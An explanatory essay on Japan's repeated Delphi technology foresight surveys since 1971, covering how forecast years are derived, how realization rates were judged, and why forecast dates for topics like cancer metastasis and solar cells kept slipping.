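# Repeated Technology Foresight Surveys and the Drift of Expert Forecasts

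## What is a technology foresight survey, and how does it turn opinions into dates?

A technology foresight survey is a questionnaire in which a government, or an institute working for one, asks experts which technologies matter and when they will arrive, to help guide policy. Japan has the longest series. Its first survey came out in 1971, and the government has repeated it about every five years since, each time asking a few thousand researchers, engineers and managers about several hundred possible developments. The questions cover roughly the next thirty years and range from solar cells to earthquake warnings and nursing robots. Germany ran its own version of the 1992 questionnaire a year later, and since 2016 other researchers have asked AI specialists similar questions about their own field. Because the Japanese surveys kept returning to the same subjects, anyone can now compare what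 specialists expected in 1977 or 1992 with what their successors expected, and see which way the dates moved.

### One topic, from committee to forecast year

The Japanese questionnaires have included the prevention of metastasis, the spread of a cancer from where it began to other organs, since 1977. In the fifth survey, the statement read "practical use of effective measures against cancer metastasis". The organisers call such a statement a topic, and committees of specialists write the topics for each field.

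The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a Japanese government research institute, ran that survey, the first it was responsible for. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, it approached 3,334 people in July 1991 and 2,781 replied. They rated each topic's importance, estimated when it would come true, compared Japan's research with that of other countries and named the obstacles. In December NISTEP gave those 2,781 people a summary of everybody's answers and asked them to reconsider, and 2,385 replied. The organisers then put the answers in order from the earliest year to the latest and took the middle one, the median, as the forecast year. The life-science respondents' forecast year for metastasis was 2007.

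Each pass of the questionnaire is called a round, and a complete survey is called a wave. The fifth wave had two rounds, and the published dates come only from the second.

### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, the same people answer the same questions again after seeing the group's earlier answers. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an outline of the twelfth survey, explains that RAND, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s and that its name comes from the Greek site of the oracle. The method lets a group pool its judgement without meeting, so nobody defers to the most senior person or loses face by changing an answer. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), a study of the Japanese programme, adds that the method suited a setting where people wanted consensus without open confrontation.

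NISTEP notes that the method is poor at catching breakthroughs because minority opinions disappear. Answers converge in the second round, which Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions*, a NISTEP review of the early waves, attributes to respondents adopting mainstream views. A narrower spread could mean that people learned something from the summary, or only that they moved towards the majority. The second round can also change the dates themselves. In *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) found that dates in the tenth survey moved later after the second round for about a fifth of the topics.

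The "experts" in these surveys vary in how well they know the topics. For the eleventh survey, 74 specialists in seven subcommittees drew up 702 topics. MEXT, the education and science ministry, set out beforehand how the organisers planned to recruit respondents. They would first contact about 2,000 people already in NISTEP's network, then some 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and then issue a general call that included about 130,000 registered users of a national researcher database. In the twelfth survey, respondents chose topics from any field and graded their own expertise on each. "Low" expertise covered someone who had read specialist literature on the subject or heard an expert talk about it.

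Total respondent counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people contributed to a particular date. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要*, a summary of the eleventh survey, reports 1,887 respondents for health and life sciences but only 477 for cities, construction and transport. Although more than 5,000 people took part, a forecast year for a new kind of bridge inspection rests on a few hundred opinions at most.

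### From ticked boxes to a single year

Respondents to the eleventh survey ticked one box: already realized, 2025 or earlier, one of five bands from 2026–2030 to 2046–2050, 2051 or later, will not be realized, or don't know. NISTEP still publishes single years such as 2032, which requires some interpolation within the bands.

In an invented example with 100 respondents, 5 choose 2025 or earlier, 30 choose 2026–2030, 35 choose 2031–2035, 20 choose 2036–2040 and 10 choose 2041–2045. Counting from the earliest answer, the fiftieth person is the fifteenth of the 35 in the 2031–2035 band. If those 35 are spread evenly over the five years, the fiftieth falls 15/35 × 5, or about 2.1 years, into the band, so the median, which is the forecast year, is 2033. The same count for the twenty-fifth and seventy-fifth people gives the lower and upper quartiles, 2029 and 2037. The eight years between them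 are the interquartile range. Yokoo reproduces the chart that NISTEP uses to show these results, a small pentagon whose left edge, peak and right edge mark the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. The pentagon is usually narrower in the second round.

The forecast year is the median of the dates respondents named, so a topic that is still unrealized in that year is consistent with what half of them expected. The interquartile range measures how much respondents disagree with one another, not how unsure each of them is. If respondents are all very unsure but tick the same box, the range is still narrow. The median leaves out respondents who tick "will not be realized" or "don't know", because they name no year.

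Since the eighth survey, in 2005, the organisers have asked for two dates per topic. Technical realization is when the technology first works somewhere in the world, for instance when a laboratory can expect to reach the intended performance. Social realization is when people in Japan can use it as a product or service. The gap between the two dates varies widely. For inspecting bridges and other infrastructure without damaging them, the eleventh survey's respondents gave 2025 and 2026. For a drug against metastasis, the ninth survey's dates were 2023 and 2032. Before 2005, the organisers asked for only one date, and the topic's wording indicated which stage was meant, through phrases such as "development of", "practical use of" or "widespread use of". Anyone comparing a 2001 forecast with a 2005 one must therefore first decide which of the two 2005 dates corresponds to the earlier one.

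The importance index, which averages respondents' ratings of a topic's importance, is also hard to compare across surveys because its scale has changed. In the tenth survey, "very high" counted 4 and "very low" counted 1. In the eleventh, according to NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), the range ran from +2 to −2, with 0 for neither high nor low. NISTEP's search tool for all the waves uses a scale of 0 to 100. It shows an eleventh-survey topic on farm robots and AI that scored 1.57 as 89, which matches (1.57 + 2) ÷ 4 × 100. For the twelfth survey, Keguan Japan's *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, a science news report, describes an index from 0 to 2. If that is right, low ratings can no longer pull a score below zero, and some topics may look more important than before with no change in opinion.

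### Twelve waves

The table lists the year each wave's results appeared and the number of respondents who completed the final round. Numbers marked "about" are rounded.

| Wave | Year | Topics | Respondents | Horizon | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 2000 | Science and Technology Agency |
| 2 | 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 2005 | Science and Technology Agency |
| 3 | 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 2010 | Science and Technology Agency |
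| 4 | 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2015 | Science and Technology Agency |
| 5 | 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2020 | NISTEP |
| 6 | 1997 | 1,072 | about 3,600 | 2025 | NISTEP |
| 7 | 2001 | 1,065 | about 3,100 | 2030 | NISTEP |
| 8 | 2005 | 858 | about 2,200 | 2035 | NISTEP with the Institute for Future Technology |
| 9 | 2010 | 832 | about 2,900 | 2040 | NISTEP |
| 10 | 2015 | 932 | about 4,300 | 2050 | NISTEP |
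| 11 | 2019 | 702 | 5,352 | 2050 | NISTEP |
| 12 | 2025 | 836 | over 4,700 | 2055 | NISTEP |

NISTEP's breakdown by age and employer gives larger totals, 6,079 for the tenth survey and 6,988 for the eleventh, because it counts a person once for every field in which they answered.

The twelfth wave went to experts in the summer of 2024, and NISTEP published the Delphi results in May 2025. The overall report followed on 6 March 2026, because the Delphi survey is now one of four parts, along with a scan for early signs of change, a study of the futures that citizens and young people want, and a set of scenarios. The tenth wave was the first to run online, which Cuhls found surprisingly late for Japanese scientists. The organisers had long argued that people were used to paper.

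### What the government wants from the surveys

The first surveys had no explicit role in public policy. According to Cuhls, the country was catching up with the industrialized nations, companies did most of the research, and the government felt it lacked a strategic vision. A shared picture of the future was supposed to steer industry. It did so quite directly at least once, in 1972, when ministries used the Delphi results to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.

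The surveys later became more closely tied to public spending. Since 1996 Japan has set its science policy in five-year Basic Plans. NISTEP designed the eighth survey specifically to supply material for the next plan and worked directly with the council drafting it. The twelfth is meant for a wider audience that includes funding agencies and companies. An October 2025 paper on the Cabinet Office's website lists the survey, which covers 836 topics, among the tools for identifying strategically important technologies.

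This purpose makes it hard to judge the forecasts right or wrong. Cuhls calls direct evaluation of the "prediction" nonsense because people act on the results. If officials read that a technology is distant and unimportant and withdraw support, the technology fails to arrive, and they may have wanted the survey for exactly that kind of decision. Committees also include topics to start a discussion. Yokoo notes that incompatible technologies sometimes appear side by side as options, so they may not all be able to succeed.

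The objection is a good reason not to grade the surveys by the share of topics that came true, but a weaker reason not to examine the dates at all. The questionnaire explicitly asks respondents to predict when a topic will be realized, and NISTEP has had expert panels check old topics since the fifth survey. By 2009 those panels judged that about 70 percent of the topics from the first five waves had come true in full or in part, a share known as the realization rate. They most often attributed the failures to technical problems, which a change of government priorities does not obviously explain. Cuhls also reports that one criticism in an official evaluation of the programme was that policymakers did not know about foresight at all. Forecasts that few officials read are unlikely to have had much effect on which topics came true.

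Every date depends on an unstated assumption about money and policy. Respondents may assume that support will continue, or that it will grow, and the form does not record which.

### Three explanations for a date that moves

Drift is the change in the forecast for the same or a similar topic from one survey wave to the next. The slippage rate measures drift as the number of years by which the forecast year moved later, divided by the calendar years between the waves. In 1977 the forecast year for preventing metastasis was 1993. In 1992 it was 2007, at least among life-science respondents. The forecast year had moved 14 years later in 15 years, a slippage rate of 0.93. A rate of 1 means the technology is still as many years away as it was in the earlier wave, and a rate of 0 means the forecast year has not changed.

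The best reason for forecasts to drift is new evidence. Respondents to the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. Any panel that still forecast 2015 after that would have been ignoring the evidence. Drift of this kind should follow an identifiable event or result, appear among different sorts of expert at about the same time, and last unless further evidence reverses it. Evidence can also justify a later date, as when a series of trials fails.

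Passing enthusiasm is harder to identify, since people in the middle of a boom think they are responding to evidence. It shows up as a rise in attention and optimism that later falls back without the technology having arrived. Artificial intelligence is the obvious candidate in the Japanese series. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, a NISTEP study of the wording of topics, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) counted 14 topics that mentioned it in 1992, none in 2010 and 44 in the latest wave. These counts reflect the interests of the committees that write the topics, some years before publication, and do not by themselves show that respondents' dates shifted accordingly.

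A date can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered or the question changed. Japan's series is a repeated cross-section, meaning that the organisers recruit respondents afresh for each wave instead of following the same people for decades, as a true panel would. The panel composition (the mix of fields, expertise, employers and willingness to reply) can therefore shift a great deal. Company staff made up 36 percent of respondents in the tenth survey and 15 percent in the eleventh. The forecasts for metastasis illustrate how much this could matter. The 1992 survey included the topic in two fields, and life-science respondents forecast 2007 while those in health and medicine forecast 2011, although both groups had the same evidence available.

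The questions have also changed. In 1977 the committee asked about solar cells that would convert more than 20 percent of sunlight at a thousandth of the current price or less, and the forecast year was 1995. Five years later the topic specified amorphous silicon, a cheaper material, with an efficiency above 8 percent, and the forecast moved up to 1990. The committee had lowered the efficiency target, but on a chart the earlier date looks like growing confidence in solar power. By 1987 it had raised the target back to 20 percent, now for large-area amorphous cells, and the forecast moved out to 1998.

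The medians alone cannot separate these explanations, because either an influx of optimistic respondents or a real advance in the laboratory can bring a forecast year forward by five years. Telling them apart requires topics whose wording stayed the same, answers broken down by type of respondent, and an independent record of what happened in the field between the two waves.

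## How accurate were Japan's early forecasts?

The survey organisers check their own past forecasts, adding one more old wave each time. In 2009 the check gave a realization rate of about 70 percent for the first five waves. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) presents that figure under the heading "Reliability of experts' perspectives", as a measure of how far the respondents can be trusted. The measure is weaker than it looks because most of the successes are partial and the panels assessing the forecasts did not ask whether a technology had arrived on time.

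### How a panel decides that something came true

For the 2009 check, NISTEP divided the old topics among twelve panels, which also chose the topics for the ninth survey. According to Yokoo (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, the Japanese original of the English review, the panels settled each rating by discussion. They rated each topic as fully realized, partly realized or not realized, and chose a reason for each unrealized topic.

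The results depend heavily on what counts as "partly" realized. NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005), which reports the 2004 check, lists three situations: a topic contains several developments and only some have happened, its wording lacks numbers so that a reader could defend either verdict, or some of what it describes has come about. One 1992 topic, for instance, was tourist trips around the earth by spaceship, forecast for 2016. By 2009 a handful of people had paid to go into orbit, and the panel, which had to decide whether that was tourism, rated the topic "partly" realized.

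Two rules in the 2004 check also tended to push the rate up. Topics that an earlier committee had rated fully realized in 2000 kept that rating without review, so any overly generous ratings remained uncorrected. Topics with a forecast year of 2005 or later counted only if they had already come true.

The fourth survey had 1,071 topics, of which 202 had forecast years after the check. The committees counted the 64 of these that had come true early and dropped the other 138, which left 933 topics and a realization rate of 66 percent. If they had dropped all 202, the rate would have been 553 out of 869, or about 64 percent. Counting the early successes while dropping the rest therefore raised the rate only slightly.

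### Mostly partial successes

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation that has done such checks for NISTEP, collected panels' assessments from about twenty years after each survey. The table compares figures from the institute's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* with the results of the 2004 check, which are calculated from NISTEP's counts. All numbers are percentages of the topics assessed.

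| Survey | Fully, after about 20 years | Partly | Not | Fully, in 2004 | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1971) | 28 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 31 |
| 2 (1977) | 21 | 63 | 16 | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| 3 (1982) | 20 | 51 | 29 | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| 4 (1987) | 16 | 55 | 29 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 5 (1992) | 10 | 58 | 32 | – | – | – |

After twenty years, only one topic in ten from the fifth survey had come true as written. Partial successes made up 85 percent of that survey's realization rate, compared with 56 percent for the first survey. The realization rate stayed near 70 percent from one survey to the next, but the number of forecasts that came true as written fell steadily.

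The fully realized share of topics in the first survey rose from 28 to 34 percent over the years, and the shares for the second and third surveys also rose. Yokoo observes that the unrealized share, about 30 percent, does not shrink over time, and concludes that those topics were out of reach for decades or had become pointless.

The second survey's unrealized share, though, doubled from 16 percent in the 1994 check to 32 percent in 2004, which is odd because technologies that have been realized usually stay realized. The later check may have included more of the distant topics, which come true less often, or the later committee may have been stricter about what counted as "partly" realized. Either way, a difference of a few points between two surveys means little when the figure for a single survey can change by sixteen. Even the two sets of figures for the fourth survey differ by five points,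 although both describe the 2004 check.

The Institute for Future Engineering attributes the fall in full realization to a change in the kinds of topics. From the third survey on, committees wrote more topics about explaining a phenomenon and about widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions as much as on the technology, and panels that find it hard to judge often choose "partly". Topics about widespread use rose from 19 percent of the first survey to 27 percent of the fifth, and topics about explanation from 1 percent to 6. Together they rose by 13 points, while the fully realized share fell by 18, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole fall, even if every added topic had turned a full success into a partial one.

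A better candidate is the change in the mix of topics. According to the same study, topics that respondents expected in the short term made up 24 percent of the first survey and 32 percent of the second, but less than 2 percent of the fifth. Short-term forecasts come true most often, so a survey with few of them will score lower after twenty years, whoever answers it. The fall from 28 to 10 percent is therefore poor evidence that Japan's experts were getting worse at forecasting.

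### Which fields did well

Energy and transport had low realization rates in all four surveys covered by the 2004 check. In the second survey, only a third of the energy topics had come true even in part, the lowest share among twenty fields. NISTEP explains that these fields depend on systematic planning, and that larger plans need revising more often. Environment, safety, medicine and life science usually rank near the top. Information and communications have a lower overall rate but by far the largest share of fully realized topics.

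The ranking changes completely depending on how one counts partial successes. These are the fourth survey's results for some of its seventeen fields, in percent.

| Field | Fully | Partly | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 3 | 83 | 86 |
| Safety | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Communications | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| Life science | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| Health and medicine | 4 | 67 | 71 |
| Energy | 17 | 31 | 48 |
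| Transport | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| All fields | 16 | 50 | 66 |

Safety has a realization rate of 84 percent, although none of its topics fully came true. If only fully realized topics count, safety drops from second place to last, and energy overtakes life science. The ranking probably changes because communications topics tend to name a service that either exists or does not, whereas safety and environment topics describe an improvement, and some improvement nearly always occurs. Rates for a single field can also vary widely between surveys. The rate for space fell from 83 percent in the third survey to 48 percent in the fourth.

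The successful communications forecasts described a good part of what people would use the internet for, although nobody on the committees wrote the word "internet". In 1971 respondents forecast that a worldwide real-time reservation system for transport and hotels would arrive in 1980, and direct access to databanks abroad in 1987. In 1987 they forecast that in 1994 people all over the country would order leased goods and exchange second-hand ones by personal computer. In 1992 they expected the public to browse books, films and television recordings in an electronic library by 2005.

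Emergency medicine is a less clear success. The 1971 topic, forecast for 1986, was a nationwide network that would take patients quickly to a suitable hospital, and Yokoo counts it as broadly achieved. But the ninth survey included a topic on an emergency care system that could even out regional differences, forecast for 2021. Yokoo suggests that the system Japan had built no longer suited its society.

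### Why the others failed

The panels chose from a short list of reasons why a forecast had not come true: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of a rival technology, and lack of demand. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and their share grew from survey to survey. The first two surveys included many topics about society, for which the panels more often blamed social problems or lack of demand. Lack of demand was by far the most common reason for topics on home life, leisure and construction in the second survey.

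Forecasts tended to fail for different reasons in different fields. In medicine, technical problems account for more than 75 percent of failures in all five surveys. In energy, transport, construction, space and the sea, cost is also a factor and sometimes the main obstacle. In communications, panels attributed about 30 percent of the failures from the fourth and fifth surveys to a rival technology. Yokoo gives examples of each kind of failure.

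| Reason | Topic | Survey | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | An HIV vaccine | 1992 | 2003 |
| Technical problems | Rapid development of large, error-free software | 1992 | 2009 |
| Social problems | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 1992 | 2009 |
| Social problems | Organ transplants nearly as common as in Europe and the United States | 1992 | 2001 |
| Cost | Selective, economic mining of deep-sea minerals | 1992 | 2006 |
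| Cost | Power generation by coal gasification with a combined cycle | 1992 | 2005 |
| Rival technology | Automatic connection to almost every country over ISDN, a digital telephone network | 1992 | 2004 |
| Rival technology | Car navigation with an optical-fibre gyrocompass | 1992 | 2004 |
| Too little need | Programming by voice | 1977 | 1996 |
| Too little need | Subscription newspapers sent by scrambled broadcast | 1987 | 2001 |

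Some of these forecasts were wrong only about the means. Drivers did get navigation systems and readers did get newspapers on a screen, but the panels marked the topics as unrealized because the committee's wording had specified a different technology. Strict readings like these lower the realization rate, and a fair critic of the 70 percent figure has to weigh them against the generous readings that raise it.

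Respondents' importance ratings were a modest guide to which topics would come true. Over the five surveys, the topics that never came true had an average importance index of about 62 out of 100, against 65 to 67 for those that came true in part or in full. NISTEP takes this link as a sign that researchers followed through on what they had rated important, but a gap of about four points does not suggest a strong effect. When the panels gave "too little need" as the reason a topic had not come true, the original respondents had tended to rate it low as well, so their ratings were an early sign that the committee's idea had little value.

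### Were the dates right?

The 2009 panels judged whether a topic had come true after twenty years. They did not compare the forecast year with the year of arrival, so the 70 percent does not measure punctuality. Yokoo's reason is that the year of arrival is often hard to pin down. It is not obvious, for example, in which year a reservation system becomes "worldwide". Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa (2015), in *予測が実現した課題に関する科学技術白書の重要施策の推移*, make the same point about their examples of network services. The panels rated the 1971 reservation system as realized by 1992, and would have given it the same rating whether it arrived in 1979, a year early, or in 1991, eleven years late.

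The 2004 check offers a rough test because NISTEP grouped the topics by how far ahead the forecast year was. These are the shares of topics that had come true at least in part, for every survey except the third:

| Years from survey to forecast year | Realized, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | about 90% |
| 11–15 | 80% |
| 16–20 | 70% |
| 21–25 | 50% |
| 25–30 | 30% |

NISTEP concluded that forecasts for the near future are quite accurate. The higher realization rate for near-term topics is evidence that respondents could tell easy problems from hard ones, which the overall rate doesn't show. It is much weaker evidence that they got the dates right, because near-term topics also had the most time to be realized late. By 2004, a topic from the 1971 survey with a forecast year of 1980 had had 24 extra years, while one with a forecast year of 2000 had had four.

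Lateness is easier to see in the table's longest-range forecasts, which were on the whole too early. Only the first two surveys had topics forecast 25 to 30 years ahead whose dates had arrived by 2004. If technologies arrived before their forecast year as often as after it, about half of these topics, and probably a few more, should have come true by the time of the check. About 30 percent had, counting partial successes. Committees kept asking about some topics that repeatedly missed their dates, including cancer metastasis, high-efficiency solar cells and urban traffic control.

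Some topics came true earlier than forecast, too. About twenty years after each survey, panels found that 20 to 30 percent of the topics whose forecast year still lay ahead had already come true in full or in part. In the fifth survey, thirteen topics did so more than five years early, nine of them in life science or health. Life-science respondents had forecast 46 topics, nearly half of those in their field, for 2010 or later, and the panels judged that 29 of these had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many distant topics, but only one or two in each field came true early. In the fourth survey, 17 of 34 distant life-science topics came true early, compared with 3 of 25 in energy.

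Yokoo offers two reasons for the difference. Breakthroughs in life science can come from anywhere in the world, and Delphi surveys tend to miss them. The field's long-term aims are also clear and seldom change. Yokoo then warns against assuming that a hard medical problem must take a long time to solve.

The counts overstate the evidence for this warning, though the warning may be sound. All thirteen of the early topics from 1992 were only partly realized. They include an explanation of the neurobiological basis of emotion, an explanation of why individuals age, along with a therapy based on it, and gene therapy for many inherited diseases. The strangest is the restoration of balance to the earth's heat budget through human effort, which respondents forecast for 2016 and the panel considered partly realized by the end of 2009. When a topic is about explaining a mechanism, researchers explain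 part of it almost at once, so it counts as "partly realized" long before anybody would say the problem is solved.

Of the 64 early arrivals in the fourth survey, 61 were only partial. The three that had fully arrived were the control of gene expression in higher organisms, the extraction of oil from oil sands, and an understanding of group behaviour good enough to help design information systems. They were forecast for 2005, 2005 and 2006 respectively, and the check took place in 2004. All three were therefore early, but this evidence does not show by how much, and a technology could count as early by arriving just one year ahead of its forecast.

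Cloning is the best-known case of events overtaking the experts. In 1971, respondents forecast that scientists would produce genetically identical laboratory animals from cultured body cells in 2000. In 1992, respondents expected a technique for growing an animal from an embryonic stem cell in 2011. The sixth survey's panel, which answered just before the arrival of Dolly the sheep in 1997, forecast cloned livestock in 2015, so the 1971 panel came closer.

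Yokoo does not give the 1971 respondents much credit for this. According to the Japanese review, their forecast date shows only that about half of them thought cloning possible in the long run. Yokoo considers the case a typical example of a breakthrough that the Delphi method misses.

The miss in the sixth survey is also less striking than the eighteen-year gap implies. In Japanese, the topic asked when cloning livestock from body cells would come into practical use, and one sheep in a laboratory is far from that. The respondents failed to foresee the first success, but Dolly's birth does not show whether 2015 was a bad date for practical use.

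### How much is the 70 percent worth?

Someone with no expertise who predicted that everything on the list would eventually happen, at least in part, would have been right about 70 percent of the time. None of the checks compares the experts with such a simple rule. Committees also select the topics, and in the eighth survey they were generally supposed to choose developments they thought possible within the thirty-year horizon. If a list consists largely of plausible developments, a high realization rate reflects well on the committee that wrote it, but it is weak evidence that the thousands of people who supplied the dates forecast well.

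The figure also depends heavily on how much a partial success counts. Counting each one as half a success would give 46 percent for the first survey and 39 percent for the fifth, twenty years on. There is no correct weight, because "partly" covers both a technology that lacks one feature and a forecast too vague to settle. But a reader who hears that 70 percent of the forecasts came true is unlikely to imagine a survey in which 10 percent fully came true.

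The 2004 committees and the 2009 panels consisted of specialists who were also preparing the next survey, and they assessed the expectations of their own professional community. Specialists are probably the only people who could judge many of the topics, but using them carries a known risk of bias. When NISTEP asked respondents to the eighth survey about the benefits of research areas in their own field and in others, insiders generally gave higher scores than outsiders. For several areas of space research and management, the gap was two points or more on a ten-point scale. That comparison concerns expected benefits rather than past achievements, but the same loyalty could easily lead assessors to mark a topic as "partly" realized instead of "not yet". A second panel of outsiders, rating the same topics without seeing the first verdicts, would show how large the effect is.

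The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes a later check that changed the procedure. It was done for NISTEP and covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The assessors first searched for documents, such as press releases and news reports, that could show whether a topic had come true. If the documents were inconclusive, they asked NISTEP's network of experts in an online questionnaire. They then discussed the results with specialists in each field in meetings and interviews. The assessors could also answer "unknown", and for topics that had come true they could note whether research or demand had driven the development. Kurogi and Yokoo (2023), in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, then reported for NISTEP on what had become of past topics after twenty years.

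The realization rate was again about 70 percent, but the set of topics was not comparable with the earlier ones. It consisted of all 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had already judged unrealized. Those 147 made up 9 percent of the total and must have lowered the rate. If none of them had come true since, the rate for the other topics would be about 77 percent. A direct comparison would require assessing the same topics with both the old and new methods.

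Asking for documents is a clear improvement because assessors have to cite evidence rather than rely on a general impression of the field, which makes their verdicts easier to check. But press releases are better evidence that a laboratory has achieved something than that people commonly use it, and over a quarter of the topics in the older surveys were about widespread use. The final stage also relied on people who had worked on the foresight surveys before, so the new method did not make the judges more independent.

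The organisers have a reasonable defence, though mainly of the surveys rather than the dates. Yokoo argues that a 70 percent realization rate is a good result for a list that includes long shots and mutually exclusive options, and that it shows a certain reliability. The argument has some force, since such topics can go unrealized without any mistake by the respondents. Yokoo also concedes that the surveys may have missed important technologies, which the realization rate cannot show because it covers only topics that a committee thought of.

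In the eighth survey's report, the chairman of the committee went further and asked officials to remember that the results show how expert opinion is distributed and not necessarily the "truth". The chairman also asked them to treat the results as a starting point and examine them from other angles. This advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with using the 70 percent as evidence that the experts are reliable. The published rates don't show how many of the failures were unlikely topics that a committee had included to provoke discussion, so any allowance for them is a guess.

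## Why do some technologies stay equally far away in every survey?

A committee has little reason to ask again about a technology that has already arrived, so the topics that Japan's experts have forecast dates for four or five times are mostly ones that failed to come true. The forecast years for these topics have moved later by about one year for each year that passed. Even reasonable forecasters would produce this pattern, though the experts may have been too hopeful and not learned from it.

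### Three dates that kept moving

Yokoo traces the forecast years for three goals through the surveys: preventing cancer metastasis, making large solar cells with 20 percent efficiency, and controlling traffic across a whole city.

| Survey | Metastasis | Solar cells | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | not asked | 1984 | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1995 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 / 2003 | 1990 | 1997 |
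| 1987 | 2002 / 2005 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 / 2011 | 2004 | 2003 |
| 2010 | 2023 (technique), 2032 (clinical use) | 2019 (technique), 2027 (general use) | split into several topics |

The metastasis question has two forecast dates in each survey from 1982 to 1992 because respondents in two fields answered it. Both groups answered it again in 1997 and gave 2013, according to NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997). That is 20 years later than the date forecast in 1977, so the slippage rate over those 20 years is exactly 1. Using the earlier date where there are two, respondents put success 16, 17, 15, 15 and 16 years ahead in the five surveys from 1977 to 1997.

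The wording of the question varied more than the distance to the forecast date. The 1977 committee asked about practical use, the 1982 and 1987 committees asked only about development, and the 1992 committee asked about practical use again. The change in wording cannot explain why the date moved six to ten years later in 1982, because the goal had become easier. The return to practical use may explain some of the five or six years added in 1992.

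By the ninth survey, the topic was the development of drugs that prevent metastasis. The slippage rate since 1977 is 0.91 measured to the forecast date for the technique (2023) and 1.18 measured to the date for clinical use (2032). Both rates are rough because the two dates are estimates within a decade. The survey form, reproduced in NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), offered only ten-year boxes for dates between 2021 and 2040.

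The solar cell topics allow only one clean comparison. The 1987 and 1992 surveys both asked about large amorphous silicon cells that convert more than 20 percent of sunlight, and the forecast year moved from 1998 to 2004. That is six years in five, a rate of 1.2. The earlier rows describe different products, two of which have been achieved: a cell material with more than 20 percent efficiency (the 1971 topic) and an amorphous cell with more than 8 percent (the 1982 topic). The ninth survey kept the requirements for 20 percent efficiency and a large area, added low cost, and no longer specified the material. Its two forecast dates give rates of 0.91 and 1.26 since 1987.

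The traffic topic had the same wording in 1971 and 1977, covering cities of more than about a million people, and its forecast date became 13 years later in those six years, a rate of 2.2 years per year. In 1982 the committee made the topic harder by extending it to cities of half a million and asking for wide use, but the date moved by only one year. The 1987 and 1992 surveys shared a wording, and the rate between them was 1. From 1971 to 1992 the date moved 20 years in 21, a rate of 0.95. Later surveys changed the goal. The eighth asked about managing the demand for travel, and the ninth had separate topics such as working from home and automated driving on expressways.

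Yokoo presents all three as examples of unrealized topics, so they are weak evidence of how often dates slip. The sixth survey's committees repeated 380 topics from the fifth survey unchanged, and NISTEP compared the two sets of dates in 382 pairs, since a few topics had appeared in two fields. The average forecast year moved from 2006.8 to 2013.1, a slip of 6.3 years over a five-year interval, or a slippage rate of 1.26. Of the 382 dates, 342 moved at least three years later and two moved at least three years earlier. One of the two was gene therapy for genetic disorders, which moved from 2016 to 2012. The largest slip was 15 years, for making protein from carbon dioxide and ammonia. The date for predicting major earthquakes several days ahead moved from 2010 to 2023.

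Forecasts slipped in every field, with the average slip ranging from 3.9 years in information technology to 8.8 years in production. NISTEP left out topics dated after 2026, so the true average was probably a little higher.

### What a rational revision looks like

Suppose somebody gives a technology a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2007, but already knows they will say 40 percent next year. They already have reason to lower the estimate, so they should say 40 percent now. In general, the probability a person gives today that an event happens by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities they might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols, p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]. Revisions can be large, but the forecaster should not expect them to go up or down on average.

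Economists have tested whether forecast revisions are predictable. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when it was made. The last revision of an efficient forecast should not help predict the next. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices, Nordhaus found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. In an earlier version, Nordhaus (1985) explains that following the revisions of a forecast for one event can give a more powerful test than comparing forecasts of different events, which is what most studies do.

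The likely cause is that experts revise their forecasts too slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters took in news slowly, in a pattern that fits a dislike of large, sudden changes. If the same is true of forecasts about metastasis, experts would add a few years to the date after a failed line of research and a few more in the next survey, even though the evidence justified the whole delay the first time.

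Forecasters can also err in the opposite direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare how much people's probabilities move with how much more certain they become. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero once the answer is known. The 2019 version of the paper applies the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20 percent more than they should have.

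*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain why both errors occur. In an experiment and in betting and financial market data, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Five years without much progress in a laboratory are weak evidence, and the failure of a whole class of drugs is strong evidence, so we cannot infer from this research which way Japan's panels would err.

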